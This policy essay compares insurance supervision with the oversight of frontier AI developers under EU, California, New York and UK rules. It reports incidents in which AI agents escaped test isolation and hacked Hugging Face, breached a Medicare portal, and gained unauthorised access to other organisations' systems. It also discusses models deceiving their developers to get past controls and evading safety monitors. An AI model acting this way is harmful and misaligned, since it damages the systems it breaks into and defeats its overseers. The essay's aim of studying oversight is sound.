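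| How often | Model Report at release, with regular updates for the most capable models | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can it demand answers? | Yes | No express power | No express power, but it can make reporting rules |
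| Can it examine a model? | Yes, under conditions | No | No |
| Can it order changes? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it stop a release? | It can restrict or withdraw a model | No | Not on safety grounds |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The table leaves out other investigative powers that attorneys general in both states may have under general state law. These powers help to prove that a company broke a rule. They are less useful to an official who has read a lawful but worrying summary and wants to know more.

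### An AI office inside an insurance supervisor

New York's AI office is in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which also supervises insurers. Larger New York insurers file an ORSA summary report with DFS every year under its insurance Regulation 203. From January 2027, DFS will also receive assessments of catastrophic risk from AI developers.

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The amended RAISE Act places it within DFS and makes it report to the superintendent, so the head of insurance supervision in New York is also responsible for the AI office. In February 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, then the department's acting superintendent, described DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026). That description suggests more distance from the department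 than the Act provides.

DIGIT does not gain the department's powers over insurers, because the RAISE Act contains no equivalent of an insurance examination. The two kinds of report also go to different staff. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul announced his hiring on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. If ten large developers register and each sends four summaries a year, DIGIT will receive one about every nine days. One person could read them all but could not test the models they describe.

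The department has built up a specialist team before. Asrow testified that, while she was in charge, it tripled the staff of its virtual currency unit, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. DIGIT can recover its costs from developers, so its growth need not depend entirely on the state budget. But the currency unit supervised companies that needed a licence, so it had more influence over them than DIGIT has over developers.

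The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched in November, will be another source of expertise. It connects more than 80 scientists who will independently evaluate advanced models. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports initial support of $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state university system, with additional state funding. The centre will work with DIGIT at the state's request. Its scientists can test any publicly available model, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to test one that a company uses only internally.

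### Incidents and internal models

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. The company had switched off the usual safeguards for the test and expected the agents to stay isolated from one another. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

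The RAISE Act might not have required OpenAI to report this hack within 72 hours. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A hack with no injuries and ordinary costs would probably not qualify.

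The agents' escape might also fall under another category, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. The escape may have involved such deception, but a lawyer could argue that the agents found an unplanned connection without deceiving anyone. By comparison, an insurer must tell its supervisor about a mere risk of breaching the SCR within three months.

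The quarterly summary could reveal more about such a case than the incident report, if the developer had assessed the risk. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets the office send reports to other government bodies and exempts what it sends from public records requests. Sharing reports this way would resemble how insurance supervisors exchange group ORSA reports in a supervisory college, though states without their own AI law would have little power to act on what they read.

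### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025. An executive order that month called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress.

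Illinois also has a law, SB 315, that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If a federal standard for incident reports is at least as strict as New York's, the state's DIGIT may let developers follow it instead, as long as they send New York a copy. This provision covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to file the quarterly summaries unless Congress or a court overrode the state law.

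### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signers. The commitments include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

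On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

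These goals resemble Solvency II's governance rules for insurers, but none of the four deadlines is for sending a risk assessment to the government. The accord also gives no official the power to fine a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a critical one. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

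State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a company promises in its New York framework to have an outside auditor check its safeguards every year, and then cancels the audit, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking the framework. A company can avoid this by leaving the promise out of the framework. Open Magazine reports that the White House is also considering making the accord binding regulation. That could produce a federal regulator with real powers, or a light federal standard that Congress uses to replace the state laws.

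### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body in the government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, sometimes before release. In late 2024, the institute and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

The institute does not license models, and developers give it access by agreement. It cannot fine a company that refuses, order changes or block a release. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and may be ahead of the other authorities in technical skill. Its influence depends on developers wanting its help and on what it publishes or tells ministers. A developer that disliked the results could decline to provide its next model, so the institute has to stay on good terms with developers. An insurance supervisor could, if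 necessary, do its work without the goodwill of insurers.

### How the powers have been used so far

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it has used them, because it can request documents or hold a dialogue without announcing it. The Commission's most prominent case on generative AI began earlier under another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That investigation concerns a platform's duties, so it is weak evidence of how the AI Office will treat a developer's Model Report. Lawfare expects the office's early choices to determine whether developers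 see the Code as "a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture".

California has received quarterly summaries from developers since 2026 under rules that keep them confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the report need not describe how officials used the summaries. New York's equivalent reports start in January 2028.

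New York cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act's main duties. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations, which has a leader but is still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Dividing the work between DIGIT and the attorney general adds a step that insurance supervisors usually avoid. If DIGIT sees a problem in a summary, it has to persuade the attorney general to bring a case, which requires a legal violation.

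### What makes a regulator weaker

An AI regulator can be weaker than an insurance supervisor in five ways. It may have no licence to withdraw, no standing right of inspection, power to impose only small fines, few staff, or no agreed measure of risk. Each of the authorities above is weaker in at least two of these ways.

| Weakness | EU AI Office | California | New York | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
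| No licence to withdraw | Yes, but it can withdraw a model | Yes | Yes, registration only | Yes |
| No standing right of inspection | Partly, since evaluations need specific grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small fines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, it has none |
| Few staff | Unclear for model risks | Yes, no dedicated AI office in the law | Yes, at the start | No |
| No agreed measure of risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

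Having no licence to withdraw matters least for the AI Office, because taking a company's best model off the EU market could cost the company almost as much as losing a licence. It would also do less unintended harm, since the company could keep selling its other models. The AI Office is weaker on inspection, because it can evaluate a model only when documents are incomplete or it suspects a systemic risk, whereas an insurance supervisor can visit an insurer routinely.

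The state fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Insurance supervisors do not rely mainly on fines. In the Eurovita case, IVASS could also block dividends and take control of the company. Neither US state has comparable powers over AI developers.

Staffing is easier to improve than legal powers, as New York's virtual currency unit shows. There are also few developers, so an AI regulator overseeing ten companies might need fewer people than an insurance supervisor does, if they had the right skills. It would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.

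None of the four authorities has an agreed measure of risk, and a larger budget or higher fines would not provide one. Insurance supervisors can compare an insurer's ORSA with the SCR, which has a fixed confidence level and time period. The numbers in AI laws do not measure the risk of a particular model. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations measure training compute, and the limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion describe how severe an event must be, not how likely it is. New York and California let each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One company could accept a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another a 0.01% chance, and both could publish frameworks that comply with the law.

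## Whether the same review could work on AI developers' self-assessments

Insurance supervisors discuss the ORSA report with the insurer, use it to plan their own work, order governance changes and, in rare cases, add to the capital requirement. An AI regulator could start similar discussions with developers almost immediately, even with few legal powers. The capital add-on is much harder to copy because supervisors calculate it from a common measure of risk that AI regulators do not have.

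### Dialogue

An insurance supervisor can check much of what an insurer tells it because it has the insurer's regular figures and earlier ORSA reports, staff who can read them, and a legal right to further information. The EU's AI Office is the only AI regulator with a clear right to answers, and no AI regulator receives standard figures on dangerous capabilities from every developer.

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, suggest that an outsider can get a developer to improve its self-assessment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report and shares non-public material with METR. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately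 support this claim. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match (METR, 2026). A supervisor's feedback letter to an insurer works in much the same way, except that the supervisor can require changes.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

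The form of a self-assessment affects how easily a regulator can question it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* addresses misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, in eight numbered claims. It then lists limitations and includes Claude's review of the assessment. A regulator could ask for the evidence behind each claim, which is harder to do with a general statement that the risk is low.

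Anthropic was also fairly frank in its August report. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages and raised two of Anthropic's four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous requests. This is encouraging, but Anthropic wants a reputation for safety, and other developers may be less willing to publish such mistakes.

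### What the withheld material changed

METR staff read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, but no other evidence, for a review published on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

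An insurance supervisor would recognise this as low gross risk with weak protection. A developer whose models are too weak to do great harm will become riskier as they improve, unless its safeguards improve as well. A regulator who read only the public report could agree with the rating of "low" without seeing why the risk could be higher next year.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while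 its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, but it left out some of Anthropic's doubt. A completeness checklist would not have caught the omission, and a regulator would need both versions to see how much doubt was missing.

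METR's access still depends on Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but neither vetoed nor redacted it. In mid-October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and accepted that it could not veto their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

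A public regulator could read such evidence in confidence, as insurance supervisors read ORSA reports. A workable dialogue would start with the developer's full internal assessment and a list of what the public version omits. The regulator would then write a letter with a few specific questions, meet the managers responsible, and check their answers against the next report. If a developer's safety argument is that its models are too weak to do harm, the regulator could ask which test result would change that conclusion and which safeguards will be ready by then. The EU's AI Office can demand this material, but the other authorities would mostly have to ask for it.

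### Planning for a handful of developers

Insurance supervisors use impact classes because they have far more insurers than they can examine closely. An AI regulator may supervise five or ten developers, and a serious failure at any of them could cause enormous harm. If it puts all of them in impact class 4, the classes won't help it decide where to send its staff.

Having few developers to review has advantages, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers when a regulator should ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. It names two favourable conditions and considers both likely to hold: developers know much more than the regulator, and the rule covers few developers. A team with 700 working days a year, like the insurance team in the earlier example, could give each of eight developers about 88 days, more than the 70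 days in the longest insurance plan. But one employee with 220 working days would have 22 days for each of ten developers.

Because every developer would be in the top impact class, a regulator could plan by subject and by event. The team with 700 days might spend 40 on each of the eight developers, or 320 in total, and 180 on one question that it puts to all of them, then hold the other 200 in reserve for new models and incidents. If two developers gave poor answers about how they monitor AI agents inside the company, the team would spend most of the reserve on them.

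METR tried a version of the shared question in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. All four companies took part voluntarily, so a common exercise is possible without legal powers. But a company with something to hide could have stayed out, and a regulator that plans its year around such an exercise needs every company to take part.

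The yearly insurance cycle is also too slow. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and a thorough review takes six. The reviewers would then fall one model further behind each year. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call unresolved findings of this kind "review debt". They propose that developers publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They accept that neither number measures safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

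A regulator could save time by reviewing the company more than the individual model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. An ORSA likewise covers the whole insurer rather than each policy it sells. If a developer uses the same monitoring system for three models, the regulator can test the system once and then look only at what is new in each model.

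The regulator would still need to assign each developer a risk class, and without an agreed measure of risk, the class would depend heavily on judgement. The regulator could score capabilities, safeguards, security, governance and past incidents from 1 to 4 and write down its reasons. The scores would be good enough to decide which developers to visit first, but probably not to justify a penalty in court.

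### Governance orders

When an insurance supervisor orders an insurer to change its governance, it relies on detailed legal standards, a right to inspect and the threat of stronger measures. The AI Office can order a developer to comply with its duties, but the standards it enforces are less detailed. The US states cannot order changes, though their attorneys general can enforce promises in a developer's own framework.

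Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company, to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators lack three things bank supervisors have: funding that a bank cannot cut off after a disagreement, because it comes from the state or a levy; a known sequence of steps from a question to an order; and the power to act at the end of it. For AI, they propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone outside the chief executive's control could block any of a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size.

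These powers would help only if the regulator used them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. The Eurovita case raised similar questions about how forcefully IVASS had acted.

A useful governance order for AI would address a specific failure. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator could order the company to name a person with authority to stop such tests, and to ensure that unexplained network traffic is reported to that person within 24 hours. It could then stage a false alarm and time the report. Like the order about an insurer's ORSA timetable,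 this would leave the technical decisions to the company.

In the United States, a regulator could ask the developer to put the 24-hour limit in its published framework, where the attorney general could enforce it, though the developer might refuse for that reason. If it agreed, the regulator would still need evidence that staff followed the rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. This resembles asking whether an ORSA led a board to cut a dividend or buy reinsurance. The count is better evidence than a signed policy, although a company could inflate it by recording trivial changes.

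### Substitutes for a capital add-on

A capital add-on is measured in the same unit as the shortfall it corrects. When the coastal insurer's requirement is €17 million too low, the supervisor adds €17 million. The insurer can raise the money or reduce its risks, and if the supervisor was right, the capital is available to pay claims. An AI regulator could impose stricter terms on a riskier developer in several ways, but each lacks some of these features.

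| Substitute | What a riskier developer would face | Main difference from a capital add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Release conditions | More or harder tests to pass before release | No effect on models used only inside the company |
| Required safeguards | Stronger monitoring, security or limits on access | The regulator must know which safeguards work, and how well |
| Waiting period | A longer delay before the next step | The cost depends on the developer's business, not on the danger |
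| Larger liability cover | More insurance, or more money set aside for claims | No realistic amount would cover the worst outcomes |

Release conditions are the easiest to explain to the public. But a developer either meets them or does not, so they work badly for the small and medium differences that an add-on can reflect. They also come too late if the danger arises during training or internal use, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

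Required safeguards reduce the risk itself, which an add-on does not do directly. But it is hard to decide how much to require. If a monitor catches 90% of an agent's harmful actions in a test, a regulator could demand 99%, but a more capable model might learn to avoid the monitor, which would make both numbers meaningless. The regulator would also be choosing how the developer reduces risk, a choice that an insurance supervisor can leave to the insurer.

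A waiting period gives people time to check a model, but the wait alone does not make the model safer. A regulator can lengthen the wait when the risk seems higher, but its cost also varies for reasons unrelated to safety. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to a developer's revenue, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost about $330 million to $490 million in lost sales. A smaller developer that expected $200 million a year from an equally dangerous model would lose a tenth as much.

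Liability cover looks most like capital, because it is an amount of money and insurers would charge more for a riskier developer. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that causes $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the developer has to carry $1 billion of cover, a fair price is only $1 million a year, so the developer pays for 1% of the expected harm. The victims would receive only 1% of their losses unless the developer could pay the rest. Insurers would also have to guess the probability, since they have no record of such accidents.

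The most practical substitute is probably a wait that ends when the developer has put specified safeguards in place and an outside team has checked them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this, which they compare to quarantine. The developer would publish a rule in advance stating what it must complete before the next step. The trigger should be simple, such as a missing test or an unresolved incident, because insurance supervisors have avoided add-ons that were too complex to justify. The regulator would also need a deadline for its own review, or a staff shortage at the regulator could delay a developer for months. Today only the AI Office could impose anything like this, and only by restricting a model under the conditions in the AI Act.

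### Starting without a measure of risk

The best argument for letting a weak regulator begin anyway comes from the IAIS, the international body of insurance supervisors. In a July 2026 note, it advises supervisors in emerging markets that they can introduce the ORSA before they finish a risk-based capital rule, and use what they learn to design the rule. It also says that supervisors in some countries don't need special legal powers to get insurers to carry out an ORSA and submit a report, because general legal provisions or "moral suasion" (persuasion without compulsion) "can suffice".

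The supervisor looks at which risks insurers name, which they expect to cost the most and what they do to reduce them. It can then decide which risks the capital formula should cover and use the insurers' stress tests to help set the size of each charge. The IAIS warns that only tests of the right severity are suitable. An insurer may have chosen a mild scenario to study its profits, and a formula based on that scenario would require too little capital.

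The IAIS suggests introducing the ORSA in stages. The supervisor explains its purpose, runs a trial with simplified reports, and then asks for descriptions of risks and governance before it asks for projections and stress tests. An AI regulator could follow the same order. In the trial, developers might describe their most serious risks and name the person responsible for each. A year later, all of them could estimate how long a misbehaving agent could work inside the company before anyone noticed, and test the estimate with the same staged incident. The results would let the regulator compare how quickly developers notice such an agent, though they would not give the probability of a catastrophe. California could try this under its present law if developers cooperated. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of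 the country and abroad.

Peru's 2024 pilot supports part of this argument, because it shows that a first attempt can produce useful information. Besides the prescribed scenarios described earlier, insurers adjusted some of the shocks in the national capital model to fit their own risks. They identified market and life insurance risk as the largest in money terms, and also highlighted business and reputational risk, which are harder to quantify. But their reports were easy to compare partly because Peru already had a common capital model. The pilot is therefore good evidence for using trial reports and templates, but it does little to show that a regulator can manage without a shared measure.

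The rest of the IAIS's advice also has limits for AI. The IAIS expects implementation to take several years in many cases, and longer in emerging markets, but AI developers may release many new models in that time. It also insists on continuous staff training, which is difficult for an office with one full-time employee.

The supervisors it advises also have more influence than "moral suasion" suggests, because insurers know that a supervisor whose request they ignore could withdraw their licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention an older example of supervision by agreement, the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. It too could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. An AI developer that refuses a request from the UK institute risks no comparable penalty.

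Finally, insurers can support their estimates with years of claims data. AI developers have no record of catastrophes, so a regulator that averaged their estimates could be averaging guesses. Developers would also have a reason to give low estimates if they knew the regulator would use their reports to set future requirements.

### The price of candour

Insurers may hold back information that could lead to a higher capital requirement, and AI developers have a similar reason to stay quiet. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous capability, and reporting it would delay a release at a cost of 50 million. If the developer hides it, there is some chance p that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine F. A developer that cares only about these costs will report the capability if:

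p × F > 50 million

If the maximum fine is 1 million, the expected fine can never reach the 50 million cost of reporting, even if the regulator always finds out. If the fine is 600 million, which is 3% of a turnover of 20 billion, reporting is cheaper than not reporting once the probability that the regulator finds out exceeds 50/600, or about 8%.

The developer might also suffer the delay after being caught, and the last column of the table includes this. All amounts are in millions, with one dollar treated as equal to one euro.

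| Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed, fine only | Chance needed if the delay follows too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 98% |
| 3 | Impossible | 94% |
| 600 | 8.3% | 7.7% |

The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the loss of customers. If discovery would cost the developer another 200 million in business, then even with a fine of 1 million it should report once the chance of detection exceeds about 25%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. Counting the fine alone, a developer that expected to pay 100 million instead of 600 million should report only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The calculation also covers only capabilities the developer knows about, since it cannot report what it has not found.

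A regulator that cannot raise its fines can try to lower the expected cost of disclosure. If a report led to a delay costing 50 million only one time in ten, its expected cost would be 5 million. A developer that did not report and was caught would face the full delay plus a fine of 1 million, so reporting would be the better choice if the chance of detection exceeded about 10%. Insurance supervisors do something similar by responding to an honest ORSA report with a discussion.

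Developers may already be somewhat candid with the California and New York offices because those offices cannot order a delay. A developer that confidentially reports a problem to them risks little, unless a more powerful authority learns of it or the developer's own framework requires it to stop. If the states gave these offices more power without making concealed problems more likely to be detected, developers might report less frankly.

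### Two cases at OpenAI

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". An insurer that breaches its SCR must tell its supervisor immediately, however small the shortfall.

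The delay alone does not prove that OpenAI hid the breach, since the company had also taken about two months to understand what its engineers had seen in May. If it was equally slow to recognise the Medicare breach, a higher fine would have helped mainly by giving it a reason to look harder. If it knew in June and waited to report it, the calculation above applies more directly. Either way, a regulator who relied on the company's own notice would have been unaware of the breach all summer.

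The second case affects the chance of detection. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

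The public evidence does not settle which account is correct. Companies can have good reason to protect confidential information, and employees to tell an evaluator more than their managers would like. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now say less to outsiders. If this reduced the chance of detection from 10% to 5%, a fine of 600 million would no longer deter concealment in the example. A regulator with a legal right to information could reduce the problem by giving employees a protected way to answer its questions, so that they would not have to work out for themselves what they may tell an outside evaluator.

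### Proposals for AI supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, is the most direct proposal to supervise AI developers the way financial firms are supervised. Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion about how to act on it. Supervisors would read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

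This flexibility suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right rules. Wills's supervisors would still have power over developers, because a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. That prohibition would serve the same purpose as licensing in insurance, since without it a developer could decline to take part.

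*From Principles to Rules* (2024) had earlier proposed that governments set broad principles for advanced AI, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and closely oversee how developers apply them. It also called for investigative powers, independent audits and an urgent effort by governments to build up their regulators. But without an equivalent of the SCR, developers and regulators could keep arguing about what is "acceptable".

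In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with some of the same elements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His risk assessments resemble the ORSA, and the wait would apply to internal use, which conditions on release don't cover. But unlike an add-on, which grows with the size of the deviation, a fixed wait would not get longer for a more dangerous model.

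### Regulatory capture and other objections

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture." Critics who make this accusation usually mean that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. Thresholds that exempt small developers reduce this danger, as lighter ORSA rules do for small insurers, but they do not help a company just above the threshold.

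Others distrust the source of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) argued that the industry should not regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. METR found that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, said the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

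A company's self-interest is a good reason to read its proposal closely, though it does not make the proposal wrong. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic that had leaked. He did not consider it clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. A bill like that could require excellent self-assessments and still leave the regulator unable to act on them. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended the company's overall record, including its support for SB 53.

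Wills worries more about supervisors who defer too much to the companies they oversee. Developers can pay far more than the state, and a supervisor who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. He also warns that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily, take on too many subjects, or become a target for hackers because of the secrets they hold. In the abstract of his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he acknowledges that supervisors have real power and are sometimes subject to little oversight, but argues that they often use that power effectively.

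Deference is a greater danger in AI than in insurance because there are so few developers. An official who leaves an insurance supervisor has hundreds of possible employers, most of which that person never examined, while an AI specialist may have only five and may have examined them all. Rotating the supervisor's staff between developers, as EIOPA recommends for insurers, would bring in fresh opinions, but staff would still have the same few possible employers. A waiting period before staff can join a developer would help more, though it would also make them harder to recruit. Authorities in Europe, the United States and Britain could review each other's work on the same developer, as insurance supervisors do in peer reviews. They would need permission to share the confidential assessments, which the New York office is one of the few to have already.
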